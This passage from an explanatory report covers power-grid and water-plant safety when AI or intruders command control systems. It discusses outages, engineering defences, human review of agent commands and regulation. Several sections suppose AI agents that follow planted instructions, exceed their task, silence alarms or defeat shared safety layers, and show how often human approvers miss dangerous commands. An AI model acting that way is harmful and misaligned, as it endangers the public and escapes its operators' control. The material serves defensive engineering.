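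Restarting a grid takes hours or days if the equipment still works, but a destroyed large transformer can take years to replace. Transformers raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers. Manufacturers build the large ones to order for a particular site, from special steel and hand-wound copper, and a limited number of factories can do it. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. The biggest weigh several hundred tonnes, and moving one can require a special rail wagon and reinforced roads.

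Customers do not usually have to wait for a new transformer to be built, because the grid has alternative routes, and power companies keep spares, share them and move units from less important sites. An outage would last until new transformers arrived from the factory only if so many failed at once that the spares ran out. An attacker would have to make them fail despite relays designed to disconnect them before they are damaged. No publicly documented cyberattack has destroyed a large grid transformer.

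### Data centres that disconnect together

A sudden loss of demand also unbalances a grid, and data centres have become large enough to cause one. They protect their computers by switching to batteries and generators when the grid's voltage dips. If dozens of data centres switch at once, power stations are suddenly producing far more electricity than the grid needs.

NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes a July 2024 fault on one transmission line that caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load disappeared, though the grid's own equipment had disconnected none of it. Most of the lasting loss came from data centres whose controls count voltage dips and, after several in a short time, keep them on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. Automatic attempts to restore the line had caused the repeated dips. Neither control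 was faulty, but nobody had checked how the two would interact.

The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, because the eastern North American grid is far larger than the one in the worked example. A bigger loss followed on 22 July 2026, after another line fault in northern Virginia. According to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected at once. The voltage then rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of those two figures, and does not explain the difference. Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, and no serious harm followed.

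The second wave was a short cascade, in which the data centres' reaction to one disturbance caused the next. Loads disconnected as the voltage rose, whereas in Iberia generators did. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary for POWER Magazine, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames designs copied from one campus to the next, which make thousands of devices react alike. He reports that NERC counted two further losses above 1 GW in 2025. He urges the industry to help write any new rules, which his employer would have to follow.

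NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also warns of large swings in computing demand within seconds, which leave little or no time to respond. When thousands of processors train one AI model, they work and pause in step, so their power demand can rise and fall together. Software that starts or stops such a job can therefore disturb a grid without access to the grid's control systems. None of the reported losses came from a malicious command or an AI system's decision.

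Regulators have moved from advice towards obligations for computing loads such as data centres. In May 2026, NERC found that power companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads and set out seven "essential actions" in *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Companies had to answer questions about the actions but face no penalty for not taking them (Morgan Lewis, *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations*, 2026). Federal regulators ordered enforceable standards in July. The proposed rules would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM each filed proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*,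 2026). PJM had said in August that NERC's first set of standards would not require data centres to stay connected through ordinary voltage dips, and that it expected that requirement in 2027.

### Where the worst-case estimates come from

Three claims recur in arguments about grid attacks. They describe very different events, and only the first is a detailed cyberattack scenario.

#### The Lloyd's scenario

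*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and 93 million people lose power. Some areas get it back within 24 hours, while others wait for weeks. The cost to the US economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version, where the damage is greater and repairs take longer.

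The scenario is a stress test to help insurers estimate what they might have to pay. It was not meant as a forecast of what a cyberattack would do, though it is sometimes quoted as one. It was presented as improbable but technologically possible. It assumes the hardest part, that one group could physically damage dozens of generators at different companies without being stopped. Stuxnet is the only known case of comparable damage by software, and it required detailed knowledge of a single plant. The scenario also includes extra deaths as hospitals, water supply and transport suffer, but nothing close to the collapse of a country.

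#### The claim that most Americans would die

People usually credit the EMP Commission with the often-repeated claim that a year without electricity would kill up to 90% of Americans, but the commission's main report on infrastructure, from 2008, contains no such estimate. In that report, the commission warned that many people might die if much of the grid stayed down for long. Congress set up the commission to study electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics and power equipment.

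The 90% figure surfaced at a congressional hearing in July 2008, when Representative Roscoe Bartlett described a then-unpublished novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which 90% of the population dies within a year. He asked the commission's chairman, William Graham, whether that was realistic. Graham replied that no one had experience of such a loss, but that a rural economy could perhaps support around 30 million people, a tenth of the population. In 2017, he and a colleague, Peter Pry, told Congress that an attack could kill up to 90% of Americans within a year.

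The 90% estimate is based on a comparison with 1860, when the United States had about 31 million people. It assumes that without electricity the country could feed only that many. It also assumes that the entire country loses power for a year, with no region recovering early and little help from abroad. The estimate leaves out rationing, grain stores, emergency generators and migration. Nobody has published a model that accounts for those factors and arrives at 90%.

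The cause is also disputed. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute concluded that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could collapse the grid across several states but would probably not cause a nationwide blackout lasting many months. Supporters of the commission called this too optimistic and pointed out that power companies fund the institute. A cyberattack would have to work differently, because it cannot burn out equipment across a whole region with a single pulse.

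Hurricane Maria, which destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, offers a limited check on the 90% death rate. The last customers waited about 11 months for power. A study by George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, or about 0.09% of the population. That estimate includes deaths from the storm itself. But many residents got power back much sooner than the last customers, and the island received food, fuel and engineers from a mainland with working power stations. The comparison therefore makes a 90% death rate look implausible when outside help is available, but it is weak evidence about an outage without such help.

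#### Losing electricity worldwide

The most careful research on a global loss of infrastructure concerns food. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) examines what would happen to harvests if infrastructure failed worldwide and farmers could no longer get fuel, fertiliser or pesticides. Based on how present yields around the world vary with the use of these inputs, it estimates that yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while stocks lasted, and by 35% to 48% in later years. Several of the researchers work with ALLFED, an organisation that promotes emergency food supplies.

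The study lists coordinated cyberattacks among the possible causes, alongside solar storms and nuclear explosions, but it assumes the collapse and does not show how an attack could cause it. It also does not estimate deaths. People might eat much of the grain now fed to animals, which would partly offset a 40% loss of yield. But food may not reach cities without fuel for lorries or power for cold stores and water pumps, and the yield figures do not capture that. The study is good evidence that a long global outage would be catastrophic, but not that one is likely.

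### What a global catastrophe would require

A blackout spanning several continents would require separate grids to fail at about the same time. The grids of continental Europe, Great Britain, the eastern and western United States, India and China are not synchronized with one another. Where direct-current cables link two such grids, a fall in frequency on one side does not automatically lower it on the other. A cascade therefore tends to end at the edge of its own grid, if not sooner. The Iberian blackout barely crossed the Pyrenees. For several grids to fail together, they would need a common cause, such as a flaw in equipment used on several continents, a coordinated campaign, or many operators relying on the same AI system that makes the same mistake everywhere. The AI scenario remains hypothetical, because the AI systems that now control plants were each trained for a particular process.

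The grids would then have to stay down. A command that only opens breakers leaves the equipment working, so crews can close the breakers by hand. To keep whole continents without power for months, an attacker would need to destroy more large equipment than the spares could replace, or repeatedly undo the repairs. The July 2026 attackers on American water utilities and the intruders in Ukraine did neither on anything near that scale.

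Finally, backup power and outside help would have to run out. Hospitals and waterworks often have diesel generators, but usually with fuel for days, not months. Refineries and pipelines need electricity themselves, so a long outage could cut off the generators' fuel supply. Anderson and Bell (2012) attributed about 90 excess deaths in New York City to the short blackout of 2003. An outage across one large country for several weeks could kill far more people and still fall well short of a global catastrophe, because other countries could send food, transformers and engineers.

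Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of all of this happening together. ENTSO-E says the same of a European grid split, a much smaller event that has had different causes each time.

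## Engineering defences when the commanding software cannot be trusted

A power grid or waterworks has to stay safe even when the software that commands it is wrong. An AI system may misread its data, follow a planted instruction or exceed its task, and an intruder may reach the controls. Engineers can limit what the software can reach, restrict the commands that the equipment accepts, and build the equipment so that a bad command does little damage.

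In guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators who install AI to check first whether an established technology would do the job, and to keep the ability to switch off AI features in products they buy. CISA's April 2026 guide deals with intruders. It adapts zero trust, in which no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network. Defenders assume that someone has already broken in and try to limit what that person can do. The same assumption suits an AI agent that operators have deliberately connected, since the agent is inside the network from the start.

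CISA warns against copying zero trust wholesale from office networks. A security check that blocks or delays a legitimate command can cause an accident in a plant.

### Limiting what software can reach

Taking controllers off the public internet is probably the cheapest defence, and it would have blocked the crude method behind the July 2026 attacks on American water utilities. But owners first have to find the exposed controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA point out that an owner whose contractor has remote access may not know a controller is exposed.

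*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with partner agencies in January 2026, recommends that every connection start from inside the plant. Contractors lose the convenience of logging in directly and instead connect to an intermediary in a buffer network, ideally only while they have a job to do. This doesn't help if an intruder or a misbehaving AI agent is working from an approved contractor's laptop during that job.

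Segmentation limits how far such an intruder can go. If the tank's controller accepts connections only from its own operator screen, an AI agent in the accounts department can't reach it. According to CISA, this protection can fail if staff misconfigure the network or write access rules that let too much through, or if a USB stick carries malware across an air gap. Segmentation also takes continuing work, and CISA notes that tools for tracking the equipment in every segment may cost too much.

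A stricter defence is a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. At the water works, a diode could send level readings out to an AI system that forecasts demand. Someone who took over that system could send nothing back through the diode. But a diode doesn't check whether the readings are true, and an operator can still type the system's bad advice into the tank's controls. NCSC advises against adding a second diode that points inwards and relying on software to make the incoming data safe, because an attacker may be able to exploit that software.

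An AI can't control anything through a one-way link out of the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of the plant, which works for AI that only reads data or gives advice. ENEOS could not run its column at Yokkaichi this way because its model has to set the valves.

An AI system that sends commands needs its own account with narrow permissions. CISA suggests setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. The AI's account could then change a tank's setpoint but not its alarm threshold, which would stop the AI from silencing alarms by raising the threshold. NCSC says monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control.

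Separate accounts also let investigators tell the AI's commands from an engineer's, unless the agent works inside an engineer's session. Many old controllers don't support individual accounts, so a newer device in front of them has to enforce the permissions. Tight permissions can also lock out staff in an emergency, so CISA insists on break-glass accounts, which bypass the normal controls. But an agent or intruder that found the password to one could bypass the controls too. NCSC wants any attempt to use a break-glass account to set off the security team's most serious alarm.

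### Checking each command

A fixed limit in the PLC, such as the tank's range of 40% to 60%, works equally well against an invented figure, a planted instruction and an intruder using the AI's account, because it depends only on the setpoint. The AI must not be able to change the limit. Fixed limits do reduce flexibility. If a large fire makes it sensible to fill the tank to 75%, someone with more authority has to override the limit.

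The check can also be done in front of the controller. The NCSC recommends letting through only messages with an expected structure and values, instead of listing every harmful one. Some firewalls can distinguish a command that reads a value from one that changes it. If the messages are encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt them first, so an intruder who takes over the firewall can read them and may be able to alter them.

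Restricting setpoints to a fixed range doesn't stop software from switching a setpoint between 40% and 60% every few seconds, which could wear out a valve even though each value is authorised. If the setpoint can move by only one percentage point a minute, the full change takes 20 minutes and staff have more time to notice it.

On a grid, rate limits have to cover the combined change in output across all sites as well as the change at each site. If each of 300 wind farms of 20 MW is allowed to change its output by 1 MW a minute, an AI system that commands all of them could remove 3,000 MW in ten minutes without breaking any farm's limit. A limit on the total would prevent this, but it must not slow the reserves that have to respond within seconds when a power station fails.

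Other checks compare a command with information that the AI does not control, such as a separate flow meter or the list of approved maintenance work. CISA describes two kinds of automatic monitoring. One is trained on past data and flags departures from normal behaviour. Its training data must cover every way the plant operates, or it may flag the first winter start-up as an attack. The other uses rules in which engineers define valid behaviour. Writing them takes more knowledge of the process, but the rules don't change when an AI controller gradually shifts how the plant normally runs. Both can produce false alarms, which distract operators and may lead to unnecessary shutdowns.

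### How many bad commands a person catches

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against leaving safety decisions to language models and want operators and engineers involved in critical decisions. They also warn that when an AI system directly influences control, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Requiring a person's approval prevents this only if that person spots bad commands.

If an AI system proposes 200 commands a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it proposes a harmful command every 50 days on average. An operator who catches 90% of them lets one through every 500 days.

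The best available measurement suggests that 90% is optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed a programming agent's commands. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check using a trained classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

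The table applies those rates to the plant that receives 200 proposals a day.

| Who checks the commands | Share of harmful commands caught | One gets through about every |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 50 days |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 53 days |
| All testers | 13.6% | 58 days |
| The automated check | 89% | 450 days |
| The automated check and the testers together | 89.6% | 480 days |
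| The operator in the example | 90% | 500 days |

The testers added little to the automated check, catching only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of the software's, they should have caught about 16. Some commands were apparently hard for both the software and the testers to recognise as dangerous.

Control-room operators may catch far more than the 13.6% that testers caught in this experiment, because operators know their plant and answer for what happens to it, whereas the testers were not working on their own projects. But an operator who receives 200 proposals a day reaches the 50th only a quarter of the way through them. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making the automated check the default in its product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

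Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In ordinary use, Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, a control room operator would probably decide more carefully when asked to approve one range of setpoints for the day than when asked to approve 200 separate changes.

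People may also lose the ability to take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when it fails, but they give no measurements. Some evidence comes from a 2014 study in which Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Water-works staff might similarly still be able to operate valves by hand but take longer to work out which valve needs adjusting.

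The agencies advise operators to practise checking an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses, for instance by listening for unusual vibration. This practice adds work for staff whose workload the AI was supposed to reduce.

### Safeguards that software cannot switch off

A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes the spring, so no command over the network can hold it shut. Similarly, an overflow pipe that can carry 20 litres a second keeps a water tank from overfilling, as long as water enters no faster than that.

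Mechanical safeguards can still fail. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) puts the failure rate of a single relief valve at about 1 in every 100 times a plant needs it. But many relief valves have a shut-off valve on one or both sides, and studies by several companies found that staff had accidentally left these shut about 1% to 4% of the time, despite seals and tags meant to keep them open. An industry handbook therefore sets the assumed failure rate for the relief valve and its shut-off valves together at 1 in 10 until the site proves otherwise.

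Relief valves need regular inspection and a safe place to discharge. They protect only against excess pressure, so they cannot help when a command opens a circuit breaker or adds too much of a chemical to drinking water.

An interlock can cover more kinds of hazard, but it may be built in software or in physical wiring. Even a separately wired switch that trips when the tank is 90% full can fail if its sensor sticks, or if someone bypasses it for maintenance and forgets to restore it. Staff have to test it, which may mean interrupting the supply.

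A local switch can also block remote commands or prevent anyone from reprogramming a controller over the network. Staff must then go to the equipment for every legitimate change, which tempts them to leave the switch in the wrong position, as happened before the Triton attack.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) usually contains programmable controllers, so it needs its own protection. CISA recommends separating safety systems from ordinary control systems, and the August 2026 advisory on Siemens equipment lists safety controllers among the attackers' targets. exida's *Cybersecurity Risks to Automated Safeguards* identifies common ways one intrusion can defeat both systems. Operators' computers may be able to bypass safety functions, engineers may configure both systems from one laptop, or the two systems may share passwords.

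CISA suggests that shutting down the process may be the right response if intruders reach the safety network, because the owner loses money but avoids an accident. Safety systems also sometimes shut plants down unnecessarily. Bridges and colleagues argue that companies install more safety functions than they need, causing false shutdowns that are expensive and expose the plant to the risks of restarting.

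When an AI system fails or its results become unreliable, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend returning to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the results must be before they switch. NCSC also asks for a tested plan to disconnect the plant from outside networks. A plant with a data diode may be able to keep sending readings out while otherwise disconnected. Manual control stops further harmful commands over the network, but only if enough trained people can reach the equipment in time.

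### Why safety layers may not multiply

Engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Himakuntala, in *Creating a LOPA Project Report*, describes the method as combining the frequency of an initial event with the probability that each independent layer fails. If the layers fail independently, engineers can multiply these values together.

Suppose a dangerous event, such as a sharp rise in pressure, happens once in 10 years. Operators fail to respond correctly to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the SIS fails 1 time in 100:

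**0.1 events a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year**

The result is one accident in 10,000 years, or a 1 in 10,000 chance in any given year. Bridges and colleagues treat such results as accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, a protection layer counts only if it is effective, independent and auditable. Even then, according to the engineering firm Kenexis, engineers may credit a layer in the ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

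Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is not valid if one fault can disable two layers. *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* gives the example of a butane storage vessel where the control system, the alarms and the safety instrumented system (SIS) all use the same pair of level sensors. For such designs, engineers need a method that represents the shared parts explicitly, such as a fault tree, which is a diagram showing the combinations of failures that lead to an accident.

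An intruder or AI agent can create such a shared failure on purpose or by accident. *Rethinking Industrial Resiliency* notes that engineers developed LOPA for operational and mechanical failures. A sensor and an alarm rarely break together by chance. But if one engineer's laptop can change both the alarm and the SIS, whoever controls the laptop can cause the dangerous event and disable both layers. The chance that both fail is then 1 instead of 1 in 1,000. If every dangerous event happened this way, the plant would have an accident every 10 years.

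Most dangerous events will still have ordinary causes, so a more realistic calculation adds the two kinds of accident:

**accidents a year = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) + x**

Here x is the yearly frequency of takeovers in which one intruder or AI causes the event and disables both layers. The table also shows the effect of a mechanical safeguard that works independently of the software.

| Takeovers | Alarm and SIS only | With a mechanical safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 | With one that fails 1 time in 100 |
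|---|---|---|---|
| None | One accident in 10,000 years | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| One in 1,000 years | About 900 years | 9,100 years | 91,000 years |
| One in 100 years | About 99 years | 990 years | 9,900 years |

If a takeover happens once in 100 years, making the safety instrumented system (SIS) ten times more reliable would lengthen the interval between accidents only from 99 years to about 100. Adding a mechanical safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 would lengthen it to 990 years. Money is therefore much better spent on keeping the layers separate, or on a safeguard that software can't reach, than on a better SIS on the same network.

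Nobody knows how often an attacker will target a plant or an AI agent will exceed its task. Past equipment failures don't predict either rate, and there are too few known cases to estimate one.

The human layer can also be weaker than it looks. Bridges and colleagues don't allow an analyst to count the same work team twice in one scenario. Counting an operator as both the approver of a command and the responder to the resulting alarm would break this rule, because the misunderstanding that led the operator to approve a harmful command could also delay the response. They add that most companies have no programme for testing how staff respond to critical alarms, so the assumed failure rate of 1 in 10 often has little evidence behind it.

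### Starting from the worst outcome

Consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method developed at Idaho National Laboratory, assumes that a determined attacker will get in and starts from the damage the attacker could do. It doesn't require an estimate of x. Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman of the laboratory describe the method in *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021).

A team first identifies the few events that the organisation could not tolerate. It then traces which equipment, software, suppliers and people each event depends on, and works out what access and knowledge an attacker would need to cause it. Finally, the team changes the design to make these events impossible where it can, and plans how to detect and recover from the rest.

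At the water works, the team might decide that the worst event is an overflow that floods the pump motor room and leaves the town without water for weeks. This can happen only if the pump is running, the outlet is closed and the 90% switch has failed. Better passwords would make it harder for an attacker to cause this. An overflow pipe to a drain, or motors mounted above the flood level, would protect the motors whether the overflow was caused by an attacker, an AI system's mistake or a worn-out switch.

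CISA's zero-trust guide likewise advises operators to prioritise equipment for protection according to physical consequences. It emphasises access controls and monitoring, whereas engineers using the laboratory's method also consider whether the plant needs a dangerous digital function at all.

The method works only if the team imagines the right disaster. Bridges and colleagues cite the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where an overfilled petrol tank led to explosions and a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks. They argue that most analysts would have expected a serious but much smaller fire. The analysis also takes experienced engineers' time. Some dangerous functions can't be removed, because a grid needs breakers that open on command.

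### Old equipment and small budgets

Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in POWER that almost no one has the money or staff to upgrade everything at once. He expects more software to lose its manufacturer's support as companies concentrate on securing newer versions. For equipment that operators can't yet replace, he recommends firewalls, segmentation and lists of approved programs.

NCSC accepts such measures only as a temporary solution. It advises operators to treat unsupported products as untrusted, never use them to enforce security, and set a date for replacing them. This advice is hard to follow for controllers that stay in use for 15 years or more. Even listing old equipment needs care. CISA warns that a standard network scan can knock an old device offline.

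Small utilities face the greatest difficulty. Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* describes NCSC's principles as designed for medium-sized to large industrial sites. Ginter works for a company that sells one-way gateways and praises the principles for recommending that kind of hardware, so he has no obvious reason to understate how widely they apply. NCSC presents the principles as goals rather than minimum requirements and tells organisations with limited resources to set priorities.

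A small water utility could start by taking its controllers off the internet, changing default passwords and keeping copies of the controllers' programs offline. A separately wired high-level switch and regular practice running the pumps by hand would protect it against many kinds of failure, whether or not AI is involved. Supervising an AI controller requires testing, monitoring and staff who can take over. A utility that can't pay for those would be safer with an ordinary control loop.

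## Laws, standards and developers' own limits

The joint guidance on AI in OT is voluntary, but binding cyber security rules apply to large parts of the grid and, in Europe, to most sizeable water companies. Few of these rules mention AI, so the duties that cover it are mostly general ones about access, suppliers and incident reports.

| Who has the duty | Main rules | Binding? | What they require for AI in plant controls |
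|---|---|---|---|
| Companies on the North American high-voltage grid | NERC's cyber security standards | Yes, with fines | Nothing specific, but general access rules apply |
| Suppliers and users of AI safety components in the EU | AI Act | From 2 December 2027 | Testing, logs and human oversight |
| Medium-sized and large utilities in the EU | NIS2 directive | Yes, through national law | Nothing specific |
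| US water utilities serving more than 3,300 people | Water infrastructure law of 2018 | Yes, but only to assess risks and plan for emergencies | Nothing |
| Developers of the most capable AI models | Their own safety frameworks | Partly, under EU and Californian law | Limits on the models' hacking ability |

### The North American grid

NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Either body can enforce them, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) counts about 1,673 US companies and public bodies that must comply.

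The standards cover the bulk electric system, which broadly means equipment running at 100 kilovolts or more and, under federal law, excludes local distribution. Many of the substations that intruders switched off in Ukraine in 2015 ran at lower voltages, and their American equivalents would mostly fall outside the standards.

Small generators can fall outside the system too. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, most wind, solar and battery plants count as part of it only if more than 75 megavolt-amperes of capacity connects at one point. A 20 MW wind farm with its own connection is well below that threshold, so 300 of them could all be excluded even though together they produce as much as several large power stations.

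NERC's standards sort the computer systems they cover into high, medium and low impact. Most are low impact and have fewer requirements. FERC's March 2026 order tightens the rules for this group because an attacker could strike many small sites at once, as happened at the Polish wind and solar farms. Companies will have to authenticate remote users, protect passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic into or out of these systems. FERC estimates the cost at about $34,000 for each of the 406 small companies affected.

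Two members of the public objected that detecting an intruder achieves little if nobody has to respond. One of them, Tammer Haddad, also asked for a federal task force to help small utilities. FERC replied that companies must already have incident response plans, and that the task force was outside the scope of the order. It also declined to order a new study of threats to low-impact systems because NERC was already reviewing its standards.

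Impact ratings can also be too low when several companies share a control centre. Under the current standard, a control centre that runs at least 1,500 MW of generation on one connected grid is rated medium impact. If five companies with 400 MW each hire the same contractor to run their plants, the contractor's control centre commands 2,000 MW, but each company counts only its own 400 MW and rates its systems low impact. FERC's auditors found two arrangements of this kind in 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* notes that FERC did not blame AI for either, but an AI service that adjusted plants for many owners would raise the same problem.

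### What grid regulators have said about AI

The nearest thing to a federal position on AI in control systems is a FERC staff report of 13 October 2026 on the year's audits. Staff found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover, and gave ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot as examples. The companies generally controlled the tools, though they handled access differently. The report ties these tools to existing rules that require companies to authorise access to protected systems and information, and to revoke it when it is no longer needed. It creates no new standard. NERC's May 2026 alert on data centres did not concern AI in control systems.

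The American Public Power Association quotes NERC's vice president for standards as saying that the operating environment is changing faster than NERC can develop standards for it. One purpose of a review that NERC published in January 2026 was to test its standards against AI.

State regulators oversee the local utilities that NERC's standards leave out, and they have only begun to examine AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that by August no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, though Arizona's had opened an inquiry. In September, New York's regulators began auditing how utilities use AI, citing a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Several bills on grid cyber security were still pending in Congress on 18 November, according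 to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026).

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

It is hard to say what counts as a safety component. The Act's definition covers a component that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. But its explanatory text on infrastructure describes systems that directly protect a plant or people and are not needed for the plant to function, such as one that monitors water pressure. That text also excludes tools used only for cyber security.

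An AI system that watches the water tank and stops the pump at 90% is clearly a safety component. A system that picks setpoints from 40% to 60% to save electricity is a doubtful case. If the system fails, the tank could overflow, which fits the definition, but its job is to run the process, not to protect it. If the definition is read to include only systems meant for protection, the high-risk rules might not cover the AI with the most control over a plant.

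The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, and show that it is accurate, robust and secure. The system must record its activity and allow a person to oversee and stop it. Suppliers of infrastructure systems can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The utility has to monitor the system, assign trained staff to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days. The fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

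These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that installs AI control in 2027 may therefore run it for years without these obligations.

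### NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on network security, applies regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. It covers electricity, gas, district heating, drinking water and waste water, among other sectors, and applies mainly to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and control access to their systems. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Managers can be personally liable for failures, and the largest organisations face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

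The directive binds a utility only through national law. The deadline for passing those laws was October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission was still sending formal warnings to 19 member states.

NIS2 sets no special conditions for AI. Its advantage is that its duties do not depend on whether AI counts as a safety component. An agent that changes a setpoint without authorisation could cause a reportable incident, whatever its intended purpose.

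### American water utilities

US water utilities have no equivalent of the CIP standards. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic control systems, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to the EPA every five years that they have reviewed both. They don't have to submit the assessment or install any particular defences.

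In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, two water industry associations joined them, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. The opponents mainly argued that the EPA had imposed a new duty without following the procedure for making rules. Small utilities also worried about the cost.

The 3,300-person threshold leaves out many of the towns least able to protect themselves. Braham, the Minnesota city whose water plant went offline in the attacks of July 2026, has fewer than 2,000 residents. No federal rule appears to require even a large water utility to take its controllers off the public internet.

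### The thresholds AI developers set themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each requires. In its April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level in cyber security if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

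On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model in cyber security, and it began releasing the model two days later. Because of the designation, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the model's full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's thresholds measure hacking ability and do not test whether a model can identify which command would damage a turbine, so the designation does not mean that Astra can wreck a plant. The designation is also in some tension with Irregular's finding that Astra failed against fully hardened targets, though failures on a few simulated targets cannot rule out success elsewhere.

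Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no comparable cyber threshold. The company assesses its models' hacking ability and decides on restrictions case by case, as it did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. This approach can let the company respond sooner to an unexpected ability, but a fixed threshold would make it easier for outsiders to check whether the company kept its promises.

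Both companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily and can rewrite them, though they now face some legal pressure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists cyber attacks among them. Neither law sets a threshold for unacceptable hacking ability.

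Restrictions on hacking requests are also aimed at attackers. They do little to limit an agent that an engineer has asked to reduce alarms, because that request doesn't look like hacking. The relevant limit in such cases comes from terms of use, such as OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure without human review. Customers are responsible for following this rule, and OpenAI may not be able to tell which of them have connected its models to equipment such as pumps.

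### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, gives selected organisations access to the model Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. POWER reports that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls. POWER names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the partners, but no power or water company. Utilities benefit indirectly when a partner repairs software they also use. Utilities that maintain open-source software for energy systems can apply for access through a separate programme.

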